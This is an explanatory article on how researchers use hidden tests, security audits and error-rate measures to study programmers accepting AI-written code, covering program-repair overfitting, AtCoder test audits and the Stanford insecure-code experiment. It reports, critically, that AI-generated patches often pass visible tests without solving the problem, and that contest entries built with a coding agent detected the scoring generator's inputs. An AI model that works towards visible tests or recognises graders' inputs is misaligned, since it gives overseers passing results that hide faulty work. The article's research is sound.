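# Hidden tests and security audits in studies of how programmers accept AI-written code

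## Why researchers hide the answer key

Programmers now get much of their code from AI systems, and someone has to decide whether each piece is good enough to keep. Researchers have run experiments to measure how well people make that decision. Participants write programs with an AI system's help or examine existing programs, and researchers then score the programs against a hidden answer key, which consists of tests or security criteria that participants did not see while working. By comparing these scores with what participants accepted, researchers can estimate how much flawed code people fail to catch.

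*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, includes a task to write a Python function that opens a file at a given path but refuses any file outside a folder named /safedir. Suppose an AI system returns code that opens the file if the path begins with "/safedir" and refuses otherwise. The programmer tries /safedir/notes.txt, which opens, and /home/notes.txt, which does not. But two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so /safedir/../home/notes.txt passes the check and opens /home/notes.txt. Anyone who can choose the path can therefore read files outside /safedir.

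The function works in ordinary use but contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Programmers mostly check code with unit tests, each of which runs one small piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A collection of tests is called a test suite. The programmer's two tries amount to a suite of two tests, and the function passes both. Test suites are the usual measure of functional correctness, meaning whether a program does what its specification asks. But they cover only the inputs that somebody thought of, and attackers look for others, so researchers who care about security add a security audit, a systematic search for vulnerabilities by people or tools following set criteria.

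### What trust and acceptance counts leave out

Asking programmers whether they trust the code would be much easier. *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, asked how much people trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work, and 14,304 answered. Of these, 48.0% trust the output when they can easily verify it, 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions, and 12.3% do not trust it for most work tasks.

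The 48% chose a sensible policy, but their answer doesn't show whether it works. The programmer with the /safedir function could honestly give the same answer, since the output looked easy to verify and two tries seemed to verify it. Trust figures also depend on how the question is worded. Stack Overflow counts 87% of respondents as having some level of trust, up from 31% a year earlier. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* gives the 2025 figure as 33%, for trust in the accuracy of AI-generated code. The 87% includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks, so much of the increase probably comes from the answer choices offered in 2026.

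Counts of accepted suggestions look more objective because software can log them without asking anyone. GitHub, the company behind the coding assistant Copilot, compared such logs with a survey of 2,047 users. According to *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022), the number of suggestions a user accepted was the best indicator of how positively the user rated the tool's effect on their productivity. That finding concerns satisfaction, and the count is the same whether the accepted suggestions are good or bad. People also often accept a suggestion to read it in place, then rewrite or delete it. The acceptance that matters for these studies comes later, when a programmer submits AI-written code or judges it correct, with or without edits.

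### Writing code and judging code

The form of AI help determines what a programmer can accept. Inline completion suggests the next lines while the programmer types. In a chat, the programmer describes a problem and copies code from the reply. A coding agent plans, writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human input, so the programmer may first see the work as a finished change across many files.

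In a production study, participants write code and researchers score what they hand in. Sandoval and colleagues ran one with inline completion and analysed code from 58 computer science students, who had two weeks to write eleven functions in C for a shopping list. The researchers randomly assigned students either to receive AI suggestions or to join a control group, which did the same tasks without the AI system. Both groups also received twelve basic visible tests, which they could run as often as they liked. The researchers later examined the code themselves for bugs and vulnerabilities. In Perry and colleagues' production study, participants queried the AI in a separate panel, and the researchers logged a reply as accepted when the participant copied it into the editor.

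A production study needs a control group. Programmers wrote vulnerable code long before AI assistants existed, so a count of flaws among people with an assistant means little unless it is compared with a count from people without one.

Production studies are weaker at isolating the decision to accept a suggestion. A flaw in the finished code may come from the AI or from the participant, and session recordings only partly show which. Scorers usually never see the suggestions that participants rejected, so nobody learns how many were fine.

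In a judgement study, participants review a finished program instead of writing one, and decide whether it is correct or secure. Because the researchers picked the programs, they know which ones are faulty and can mark every verdict right or wrong. This gives clear error rates, but the task is less realistic than ordinary programming. Participants know that they are there to judge, they have not just spent an hour getting the program to run, and they see whatever mix of good and faulty programs the researchers chose. Because participants don't produce any software, a judgement study also cannot show whether AI help makes software worse.

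### Counting the errors

Once the hidden answer key has sorted the programs into correct and faulty, each decision has one of four outcomes.

| | Participant accepts | Participant rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Program is correct** | justified acceptance | false rejection |
| **Program is faulty** | false acceptance | justified rejection |

The two kinds of error each get a rate, and stated confidence gets a measure of its own:

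- false acceptance rate = false acceptances ÷ all faulty programs
- false rejection rate = false rejections ÷ all correct programs
- overconfidence = mean stated confidence − share correct

Some papers call the false acceptance rate the "false positive rate". This can confuse readers who know software testing, where a false positive is normally a false alarm about code that is fine.

Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, does not distinguish between the two kinds of error. In an invented example, two reviewers, Ines and Karl, judge the same 100 programs, of which 60 are correct and 40 are faulty.

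| Invented figures | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted | 56 | 44 |
| Correct programs rejected | 4 | 16 |
| Faulty programs accepted | 16 | 4 |
| Faulty programs rejected | 24 | 36 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False acceptance rate | 16 ÷ 40 = 40% | 4 ÷ 40 = 10% |
| False rejection rate | 4 ÷ 60 = 6.7% | 16 ÷ 60 = 26.7% |

Ines and Karl both get 80 verdicts right, but Ines accepts four times as many faulty programs as Karl. Karl is more cautious and rejects 16 correct programs. Ines is probably the better reviewer for throwaway scripts, and Karl for code that handles passwords.

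The share of accepted programs that are faulty is easy to mistake for the false acceptance rate. Ines accepts 72 programs, of which 16 (22%) are faulty. Karl accepts 48, of which 4 (8%) are faulty. This share matters to someone who has to run the accepted code, but it depends on how many programs were faulty to begin with.

The same accepted programs also illustrate overconfidence. Suppose both reviewers state, on average, 90% confidence in the programs they accepted. Ines accepted 72 programs, of which 56 (78%) are correct, so Ines is overconfident by 12 percentage points. Karl accepted 48, of which 44 (92%) are correct, so Karl is slightly underconfident. Researchers can calculate this gap only if people state their confidence as a percentage. Many studies instead use a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which lets researchers compare groups or look for a correlation, but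 not measure how many points overconfident anyone is.

If the AI system improves until only 10 of the 100 programs are faulty, and both reviewers keep the same error rates on faulty and correct programs, Ines's accuracy rises to 90% and Karl's falls to 75%. Somebody who accepted all 100 programs unread would also reach 90%. Accuracy figures are therefore hard to compare between studies with different proportions of faulty programs, and a high figure doesn't show that anyone checked the code.

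### Copied code before AI assistants

The method is older than AI assistants. Programmers used to copy code from the web, and security researchers suspected that this spread vulnerabilities. Acar, Backes and colleagues tested the idea in an experiment, which they first presented in 2016 as *You Get Where You're Looking For* and described again in 2017 in *How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely*. They recruited 54 people who had programmed for Android phones, most of them students, and assigned each to one of four sources of help: the official Android documentation, Stack Overflow, two books, or anything the participant liked.

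Each participant then had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks in a half-built app. Every task had at least one secure solution and one insecure solution that worked just as well in ordinary use. For example, participants could store a login and password where only the app could read them or where other apps could too. The researchers had checked beforehand that each source contained a secure answer to each task, so every group could find one. They did not mention security in the introduction, and mentioned it in the instructions only where a task inherently implied it, because programmers tend to put getting the app running ahead of security in ordinary work. Afterwards, two people independently scored which solutions worked and which of the working ones were secure.

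Participants with Stack Overflow produced working solutions to 67% of tasks, compared with 40% for those with the official documentation. But 51.4% of the Stack Overflow group's working solutions were secure (18 of 35), compared with 85.7% of the documentation group's (18 of 21). Both differences were statistically significant.

The two groups were nearly equal in size, and each produced 18 solutions that were both functional and secure. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 that worked but were insecure, compared with 3 from the documentation group. So in this experiment, Stack Overflow mostly turned would-be failures into insecure code, without reducing the number of secure solutions. That is arguably worse than failure, because developers are unlikely to ship a function that doesn't run. If the study had scored only functional correctness, Stack Overflow would have looked clearly better.

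Acar and colleagues also asked participants to judge their own work, but these self-assessments were a poor substitute for scoring. Participants' stated confidence that their answer was right agreed only moderately with whether the code worked (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The confidence question did not cover security. While thinking aloud, participants did not mention security in 79% of tasks, but when asked afterwards, they said they had considered it in 60%. Some may well have considered it silently, but a direct question about security also invites participants to answer as a careful programmer would, which is a good reason to keep the criteria hidden until the work is over.

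Their observations also show that programmers sometimes accept code they don't trust. One participant said "I know this is a very bad idea" while pasting in a snippet. Another used insecure code after saying that one should not do so in a real app. Both acts count as acceptance of insecure code, even though the participants recognized the problem. People in a timed laboratory experiment have less reason to be careful than people whose customers will use the result, so such experiments may overstate how often programmers accept insecure code at work. It is hard to tell by how much from the experiments alone.

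### Held-out tests in program repair

Researchers in automated program repair ran into the same problem, though no programmer was involved. A typical repair tool tries changes to a faulty program until it passes every test in a given suite. In 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues pointed out in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* that most earlier evaluations had judged the repaired program with the same tests that guided the repair. They borrowed the remedy from machine learning, where researchers hold back part of the data to check whether a model has learned anything general.

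The researchers tested two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, on 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had submitted as homework. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The course instructor had written one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers built the other, largely with an automatic tool, to exercise every branch of a model solution. The repair tools used the instructor's suite to produce patches, while the researchers held out the other. Every finished patch passed the instructor's full suite by definition, but the median patch from either tool passed only 75% of the held-out tests. Computer scientists call this overfitting, meaning that a patch fits the tests used to produce it but fails others.

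In one example of this failure, with the two suites' roles swapped, GenProg patched a student's buggy function for finding the median of three numbers. The patched function passed all six tests guiding the repair, but for the inputs 6, 2 and 8 it returned 8. The student's original had correctly returned 6.

The students also overfit. During the homework, they could submit programs as often as they liked to an automatic grader, which reported how many tests a program passed but not what the tests were. Their final versions still often failed held-out tests, and Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the students' fixes and the tools'. If participants can check their score without limit, researchers probably need to hide the results of the tests as well as their text.

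In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined patches that earlier papers had counted as successes. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues judged the repair correct for only 2. For 37 of the 55, none of the reported patches gave the right output on the tests used to validate them. These patches had been accepted because some of the test scripts checked only that the program finished without an error code. Most patches that did pass amounted to deleting the troublesome functionality, and some introduced new vulnerabilities.

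Qi and colleagues also criticised an earlier experiment in which developers answered maintenance questions about code containing GenProg patches. The developers answered as accurately as for human-written patches and with less effort, but nothing in the procedure revealed that the GenProg patches were wrong. People can work comfortably with faulty code, so a study without an answer key will measure how easily they work and miss the faults.

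*On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) describes two methods then in use for judging whether a patch is correct. In one, the developers of a repair tool label patches by hand, including their own, which is a conflict of interest. The other uses independent, automatically generated test suites.

The problem persists with language models. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, used 449 tasks from real Python projects, with one AI-generated test per task as the visible test and the projects' own tests as the hidden ones. Of the patches that passed the visible test, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (21.8%) and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o (33.0%) failed the hidden tests. If passing the visible test counts as acceptance, these percentages are shares of accepted programs that are faulty, like Ines's 22%, and not false acceptance rates. When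 the researchers let the models revise failing patches and tests until the two agreed, the shares rose to 25.5% and 35.9%. Both models are far behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But any system that works towards a visible test, however capable, can pass it without solving the problem.

Hidden tests can still miss errors. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that without a full specification of what a program should do, any test suite is only a partial check, and hiding the suite does not make it complete. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own hidden tests, which they describe as a proxy for correctness. When a study counts a program as correct, it means that the researchers found no errors in what they chose to check.

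## How hidden tests and audits score the code

Hidden tests are unit tests that researchers run after the participant has submitted the code. If participants must write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, one test might check that it returns 5 for the list 3, 9, 5. A script runs the submitted function on every test input, usually with a time limit, and counts a wrong answer, a crash or a timeout as a failure.

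Some researchers use the rule from programming contests, where a program must pass every test, so a program that fails one of 34 tests fails overall. Others report the share of tests passed, which would give the same program 97%. The contest rule suits questions about acceptance, because someone who accepts a program with one fault has still accepted a faulty program. The share shows how close an unfinished program came to passing, but it also depends on how many easy tests the suite contains.

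The hidden tests have to go well beyond the participant's own, or they will mostly repeat results the participant already has. Sandoval and colleagues gave their students basic tests for the shopping-list program and kept back 43 more. These covered edge cases, such as swapping an item with itself, and invalid arguments, such as a negative position in the list. They also checked the state of the list after each call, since a function can report success and still corrupt the data.

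### How many tests it takes

Suppose a fault shows on a fraction q of all inputs, and a tester picks inputs at random, each independently of the others. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − q. The chance that k tests all miss it is (1 − q) multiplied by itself k times, so the chance that at least one test exposes the fault is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If a fault shows on a fifth of inputs (q = 0.2), a participant who tries two inputs will expose it with probability 1 − 0.8² = 36%, while a hidden suite of 34 tests will expose it with probability 1 − 0.8³⁴ = 99.95%. Rarer faults need far more tests to be exposed as reliably.

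| Share of inputs that show the fault | Chance that 2 tests expose it | Chance that 34 tests expose it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 99.95% | 14 |
| 1% | 2% | 29% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 3.3% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3 ÷ q tests.

The formula is less useful for vulnerabilities because q depends on who picks the inputs. Ordinary users rarely open a path containing "..", so random testing would almost never expose the flaw in the /safedir function, but an attacker would try such a path first.

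### Why real tests catch less

Real tests are rarely independent. Suppose the function that finds the second-largest number fails only on lists of negative numbers, which make up a fifth of all inputs. A tester who writes 34 lists of positive numbers will miss the fault. A tester who picks one kind of list at random and draws all 34 tests from it has a 20% chance of catching the fault, far below the 99.95% the formula gives for independent tests. People who test their own code have a similar problem, because someone who forgot about negative numbers while writing the function will probably forget them again while writing the tests.

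A recent audit shows how far off the formula can be. In the summer of 2026, GPU MODE, a community of graphics-chip programmers, held a contest for fast routines that perform QR factorization, a standard matrix calculation. Each entry had to pass 34 checks. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, ran the top five entries, all of which had passed, on 1,050 new test cases, using the organisers' own generator and checker. Every entry failed at least 3 cases, and the worst failed 357. The winner failed 155, or about 15%. If the 34 checks had been independent draws from the same mix of inputs, a routine with that failure rate would have passed them all about 0.4% of the time.

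The second-placed entry failed 46 cases, all in two of the ten families of matrices, and passed all 840 cases from the other eight. Contestants had also tuned their entries to the contest. One, who finished twelfth, described making more than 1,500 submissions in two weeks with a coding agent. Four of the five audited entries contained code that recognised the generator's typical matrices at the sizes used for scoring and treated them differently. Such tuning is less of a concern in a user study that scores each program once, after the participant has finished. Failures can still cluster in a few kinds of input there, and researchers can reduce this problem by listing the kinds of input first and then writing tests for each.

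### When the answer key is wrong

Weak test suites pass faulty programs. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe an early AI system for programming contest problems. To check their tests, they took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each. With about 12 tests per problem, 62% of these programs were wrong.

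The team then made new tests by altering existing inputs, for example by changing an integer slightly or swapping characters. They kept an altered input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests. With about 204 tests per problem, 4% of the accepted programs (2 of 50) were wrong. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be between 1% and 13%. Another 42% gave right answers but ran too slowly to count as solutions.

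Li and colleagues call the 62% and the 4% "false positive rates," but both are percentages of accepted programs, like the 22% of Ines's accepted programs that were faulty. The 62% is weak evidence about user studies because the model made up to a million attempts per problem, while a participant usually submits one. With that many attempts, some wrong program will pass a weak test suite.

The number of tests isn't a reliable guide to a test suite's quality. APPS, a collection of programming problems, had about 21 tests per problem, yet 60% of the accepted programs that researchers read were wrong, almost the same share as with 12 tests per problem. Some tests cover similar cases, and a problem can have very few tests even when the average is high.

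Even professional test suites miss some bugs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined AtCoder, a programming contest site that uses hidden tests to decide which submissions count as correct. They gave coding agents the problem statement and one human solution and had them write tests meant to break programs. Among 20,375 submissions that AtCoder had accepted, one agent's tests found bugs in 589 (2.9%), and five agents' combined tests found bugs in 906 (4.4%).

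A new test that disagrees with an official verdict may itself be wrong, so Xie and colleagues checked each disagreement. They took the expected output from eight accepted solutions and settled disputes with slow programs that try every possibility. A separate checker, written from the problem statement alone, had to confirm that the input was legal.

These checks led the researchers to drop 1,094 submissions because every input that broke them was illegal. For the first agent, a vote among a larger pool of accepted programs overturned 125 of the 729 remaining flags. Of those 125, 123 came from a single problem, which shows that one bad reference answer can fail many correct programs. The official suites still performed better overall, catching 1,136 AtCoder-rejected submissions that the first agent's tests missed.

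A reasonable program can fail a hidden test when the specification allows more than one answer. "Return the second-largest number" doesn't settle whether the answer for 9, 9, 5 is 9 or 5, but a hidden test accepts only one. For *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) collected 110 AI-written Python functions that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. AI auditors read each function without seeing the hidden tests. For 57 of the 110, none of the first three families of auditing models raised a serious objection. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of these 57 cases the specification did not settle the answer that the hidden tests required.

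The figure of 44 is rough because Dong added this classification after seeing the results, and one of the raters was the agent that had run the experiments. But other researchers had already identified twelve tasks in one of the two test collections as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and eleven of those were among the failures.

Researchers may record a false acceptance when a participant accepts a function that returns 9 for the list 9, 9, 5, even though nothing in the task showed that 9 was wrong. Unless they check each hidden test against the specification beforehand, their false acceptance rate will include both participants who checked carelessly and participants who couldn't have known what the test expected.

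### Reading the code for vulnerabilities

Automatic tools would take the least work to run a security audit. Static analysers search source code for dangerous patterns without running it. Sandoval and colleagues rejected CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, because it missed too many flaws and raised too many false alarms. They also rejected fuzzing, which runs a program on many random inputs to make it crash. A crash is good evidence of a bug, but hundreds of crashes may share one cause, and sorting them by cause is an open research problem. A program that crashes early also never reaches its later code, so flaws there go uncounted.

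In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers write security code in Java, with GitHub Copilot for one task and without it for the other. One task was to open an encrypted connection, and the other was to let a program read a user's Google mail with permission. CryptoGuard, an analyser with a reputation for precision, failed to detect the relevant mistakes in the connection task, and the researchers found no tool that could check the mail task.

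Both teams ended up reading the code by hand. At New York University, three authors read 58 student submissions and five AI-generated ones together, one function at a time, guided by compiler messages and test results. This took about 22 hours, or 66 person-hours, which is roughly an hour of expert time per program. The time required probably helps explain why these studies have so few participants.

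The three reviewers audited copies of the code that did not show whether the student had used AI. Security audits involve many borderline judgments, and a reviewer who expects AI to write insecure code may decide them against students who used it.

Raters also need a rubric, a written rule for each verdict. In the study by Perry and colleagues at Stanford, two researchers listed every mistake in the solutions, ranked the mistakes by severity, and used the list to define the grades for each task. In the /safedir task, a solution was secure if it blocked both the two-dot trick and symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another location. It was partially secure if it blocked only one of these, and insecure if it blocked neither. Raters graded code "unknown" if they could not determine its security, for example because it called a function that did not exist.

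A rubric based on participants' code covers the mistakes they made, but the researchers decide what counts as a mistake after seeing the data. Mousavi and colleagues instead took their criteria from an existing taxonomy of mistakes in using security libraries. This leaves less room to adjust the criteria to fit the results, but the criteria may require things that nobody in the study does.

### How far raters agree

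Raters can disagree, so researchers usually have two people score the same code independently. The plain percentage of matching verdicts can mislead. If nearly every program is insecure, two raters who say "insecure" almost every time will match often, even if they barely read the code. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of programs on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each rater assigned their verdicts at random in their actual proportions.

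Suppose two raters agree on 86 of 100 programs. If each calls half of the programs insecure, the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.36 ÷ 0.5 = 0.72. If each calls 90 of them insecure, p_e rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.04 ÷ 0.18 = 0.22. The raters agree equally often in both cases, but chance could account for much more of their agreement in the second.

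| Study | How the raters worked | Kappa for security |
|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Two raters graded each solution, and a majority of three authors settled disagreements | 0.68 to 0.88, depending on the task |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Two reviewers recorded whether each listed mistake was present, and discussed disagreements | 0.97 |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Three authors annotated the code together | None |

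A kappa of 0.97 doesn't make the Copilot study's audit the best of the three, because its reviewers answered narrow questions that a competent reader can usually settle, such as whether the code checks the server's hostname. The Stanford raters had to place a whole solution on a scale. They agreed least on a task about signing messages, where the grade depended on the source of randomness and the choice of elliptic curve, a technical setting of the signature method. A high kappa also doesn't show that the criteria are sensible, since two people can apply an unreasonable rule consistently.

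The three readers annotated the code jointly and produced one shared opinion, so no rate of agreement between them can be calculated. They may well have caught flaws that a lone reader would have missed, but their result doesn't show how closely a second panel would have agreed with it. Sandoval and colleagues published all their annotations, so anyone who doubts a particular judgment can look it up.

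### Severity and the unit of counting

One function in the New York University study writes an item's description into memory that the caller supplies. A student in the AI-assisted group submitted a version that passed the basic tests, but the panel counted three weaknesses in it. The panel labelled each with a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness.

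- The function never checks that the caller supplied a valid address, so it can crash.
- It doesn't handle an item without a name, a case for which the C language defines no behaviour. The researchers call this one minor.
- It writes past the end of the memory if the item's name is too long, and the user chooses the name. The length limit stood at the top of the file, where it was easy to miss.

Sandoval and colleagues counted a weakness as severe if its type was on the "Top 25" list published by MITRE, the organisation that maintains the catalogue. The first and third weaknesses are on the list, so this short function contributed three weaknesses, two of them severe. Using an outside list stops researchers from adjusting severity to suit their results. But the list ranks types of weakness across all software, so a missing check in a student's shopping-list program counts as severe even if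 the worst likely outcome is a crash.

Studies divide their totals by different quantities. Perry and colleagues reported the share of participants who wrote a secure solution to each task. Sandoval and colleagues counted weaknesses per line of code and per function, and these two rates can rank programmers differently. A per-line rate can also disagree with the total. For example, if one programmer solves a task in 100 lines with 10 flaws and another solves it in 150 lines with 12, the second has fewer flaws per line (0.08 against 0.10) but more flaws in total.

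In the New York University data, assisted students wrote longer programs and had fewer severe weaknesses per line, but slightly more per function. The rate per function seems more useful to anyone who has to run the software, because extra harmless lines lower the rate per line without removing any weaknesses.

Researchers must also decide which programs to audit. Mousavi and colleagues audited only programs that worked or needed minor fixes, and Sandoval and colleagues counted only functions that compiled. Broken code rarely ships, so this is reasonable, but it can bias the comparison. If AI help gets weaker programmers to a working program, the audit includes their code but excludes the broken code of similar programmers in the control group. The assisted group's code may then look less secure on average even if the AI made nobody's code worse. Researchers can make this bias visible by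 reporting secure programs as a share of all participants, alongside the share of working programs.

### How a strict standard hides differences

No program in the Copilot study was fully secure, with or without Copilot. Every program for the encrypted connection failed to check that the server's certificate matched its hostname, and every program for the mail task lacked several protections. Both groups would therefore have scored zero on "fully secure" even if Copilot had greatly changed how often people made the other mistakes. The researchers could compare the groups only by looking at each type of mistake separately.

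An experiment on password storage shows the effect of the cut-off more precisely. A well-designed website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Before hashing, the website adds a salt, a random value for each user, so that two people with the same password get different hashes. It also repeats the hashing thousands of times, which slows down anyone who steals the database and tries to guess the passwords.

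For *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues had 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn write the registration code for a social network. They told only half of the students to store passwords securely. They scored each solution from 0 to 7, with points for measures such as hashing, salting and repeating the hash enough times. The seventh point required a memory-hard hash function, which needs so much memory that guessing passwords on many chips at once becomes expensive. The individual scores make it possible to count how many solutions meet any chosen cut-off.

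| Score needed to count as secure | With the instruction (10 students) | Without it (10 students) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 or more | 5 | 0 |
| 6 or more | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers set the threshold at 6, which they equated with industry best practice. If they had required 7, both groups would have scored zero, and the instruction would have seemed to make no difference.

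Small technical choices also affect who passes. One student who repeated the hash 1,000 times scored 5.5 points and fell short of the passing score, while another who repeated it 20,000 times scored 6 and passed. NIST, the US standards agency, had earlier recommended at least 1,000 repetitions, but called for 10,000 in a draft of its new guidance.

A standard that is too lenient has the same effect, because everyone passes. Readers can judge a result better when researchers publish the scores for each criterion, as this team did, instead of only a verdict of secure or insecure.

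### Telling participants that security counts

The students without the instruction believed the study was about how easy certain Java tools were to use. The researchers deceived them because any mention of password storage would have revealed the study's purpose. They also made the task long enough to fill most of a working day, so that password storage was only a small part of it. During a pilot, some of these students reached a questionnaire about password storage and then went back to add it to their code. They evidently had the skill but didn't use it until the questionnaire raised the subject.

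*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to 40 students, including most of the original 20. Of the 20 students given the instruction, 14 attempted secure storage and 12 achieved some level of it. Of the 20 who did not get the instruction, 2 tried and none succeeded. The researchers counted any hashing as secure. Nine of the 12 scored 6, so by the first study's stricter standard, 9 students with the instruction and none without it would have succeeded.

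The students gave reasons for leaving security out. Eight of the 20 without the instruction did not know that hashing and salting mattered. Three said getting the code to work was more important, and two said security was not part of the task.

Such explanations may be face-saving, and the students' predictions about themselves were not much more reliable. Of 14 students who were told to store passwords securely and believed they had, 9 said they would have done so without being told. Most of the 9 were probably wrong, since only 2 of the 20 students who weren't told even tried.

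Telling participants to write secure code lets researchers learn whether people can do so when they try, rather than whether they think of security at all. The team recommends this instruction for testing how usable a security library is, because most participants who don't receive it never use the library. For studying awareness, the team recommends deceiving participants and giving them a full explanation afterwards.

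The students may have skipped security because it was only a study. Of the 28 without a secure solution, 15 said they would have written one for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* by posing as a start-up and hiring 43 freelance developers to finish the registration code for a photo-sharing site. They gave only some of the freelancers the security instruction at the start. If someone delivered code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers asked for secure storage.

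The instruction again had a statistically significant effect, and the freelancers' solutions were similar in quality to the students'. The researchers paid either €100 or €200 and found no effect of the amount. By mistake, the code they sent to the first 17 freelancers already loaded two security libraries, but none of those without the instruction acted on this hint. So the objection looks weak, at least for freelancers on a small job. The series later included company developers too, as the dissertation *Don't Blame Developers!* describes.

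The experiment with 40 Bonn students also suggests that copying code doesn't always make it less secure. All 12 students who achieved some security had copied security code from websites. Acar and colleagues had found that people who relied on Stack Overflow wrote less secure code. The two results are compatible because the Bonn students who copied security code had mostly gone looking for it, while someone who searches for any snippet that works may get an insecure one.

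Studies of AI assistants differ in what they tell participants. Perry and colleagues told participants to expect a series of security-related problems, and Mousavi and colleagues told developers that they would evaluate the code for security as well as correctness. Participants in both studies therefore had a reason to think about security. In ordinary work, where often nobody mentions security, insecure code is probably more common than in these studies, with or without AI. It is harder to predict how the announcement affects the difference between participants with an assistant and those without one. It could prompt those with an assistant to check its suggestions more carefully, which would narrow any gap. It could also help the control group more, if people find it easier to act on the warning when they write the code themselves.

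## The Stanford experiment on insecure code and confidence

The main finding of the production study by Perry and colleagues at Stanford University is that AI assistance makes people write less secure code while feeling surer of it. They released a first version in November 2022 and published the study at a security conference a year later. Their assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that continued whatever code or comment a participant typed. The results describe how people worked with that model, which was far weaker than the assistants of 2026. Schneier (2024), in *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure*, accepted the finding for "today's programmers using today's AI assistants" and declined to guess about later ones.

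### Participants and tasks

The researchers recruited 54 people from two US universities and four companies and gave each a $30 gift card. They excluded those who quit or failed a question about reading a simple loop, which left 47 participants. Undergraduates made up 66% of these, graduate students 19% and professionals 15%.

The researchers randomly assigned about two people to the assisted group for every one in the control group, partly to get more data on how people use an assistant. This left 33 people with the assistant and 14 without it. In a group of 14, one person can shift a result by 7 percentage points.

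Groups this small can also differ by chance. Similar shares had taken a security class (10 of 33 assisted participants and 4 of 14 control participants), but the median assisted participant had programmed for four years and the median control participant for six.

Everyone had two hours and could search the web, so the experiment compares an assistant plus the web with the web alone. There were six tasks:

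- Encrypt and decrypt a string with a given key, in Python.
- Sign a message with a given key, in Python.
- Open a file only if it lies inside /safedir, in Python.
- Add a student's name and age to a database table, in JavaScript.
- Turn a whole number into text with commas, such as "7,000,000", in C.
- Display a user's text in a browser window, in JavaScript.

The last task was meant to show whether participants would stop a user's text from running as a script. Many just called a function that shows a pop-up message or writes to a log, so the researchers judged the task too vague and dropped it after the study.

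### Results by task

| Task and outcome | With assistant (33 people) | Control group (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption: correct and secure | 21% | 43% |
| Encryption: insecure | 52% | 14% |
| Signing: secure | 3% | 21% |
| File sandbox: secure | 12% | 29% |
| SQL: secure | 36% | 50% |
| SQL: open to injection | 36% | 7% or 21% |
| C: secure | 21% | 14% |
| C: insecure | 33% | 43% |

The remaining answers were partly secure or impossible to grade. The SQL row has two figures for the control group because the paper is inconsistent, and the difference affects the statistics.

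In the encryption task, participants with the assistant were more likely to use trivial ciphers, such as one that swaps each letter for another (p = 0.018). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect. In a lecture about the study, Perry and colleagues show a reply in which the model combined each character of the message with a character of the key, repeating the key as needed. Anyone who can guess part of the message can work out part of the key. The code still decrypts its own output correctly, so a programmer who tests it by encrypting and decrypting a string will find nothing wrong.

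A subtler mistake was to leave out authentication. A good encryption function also returns a tag, a short code that lets the recipient detect tampering. One participant, who had 48 years of programming experience and had taken a security class, received code that used a standard cipher correctly but did not return the tag. The participant assumed the tag was unnecessary and submitted the code.

The signing task used ECDSA, a method in which each signature needs a fresh random number. The assistant suggested a particular library to some participants. On its PyPI download page, *Pure-Python ECDSA and ECDH*, the developers warn that using the same number twice immediately reveals the secret key. They also write that the library "was not designed with security in mind" and should not be used in production. The library does include a safer function that derives the number from the key and the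 message.

Only 1 of the 33 assisted participants wrote a secure signing function, compared with 3 of 14 in the control group (p = 0.039). In the lecture, Perry and colleagues suggest that control participants did better because they read the libraries' documentation, while assisted participants relied on the AI. That may explain the three successes, but similar shares of both groups made only one security mistake, using a bad source of random numbers (20 of 33 assisted participants, or 61%, and 9 of 14 control participants, or 64%). The groups differed more in how many answers the raters couldn't grade, 36% in the assisted group and 14% in the control group.

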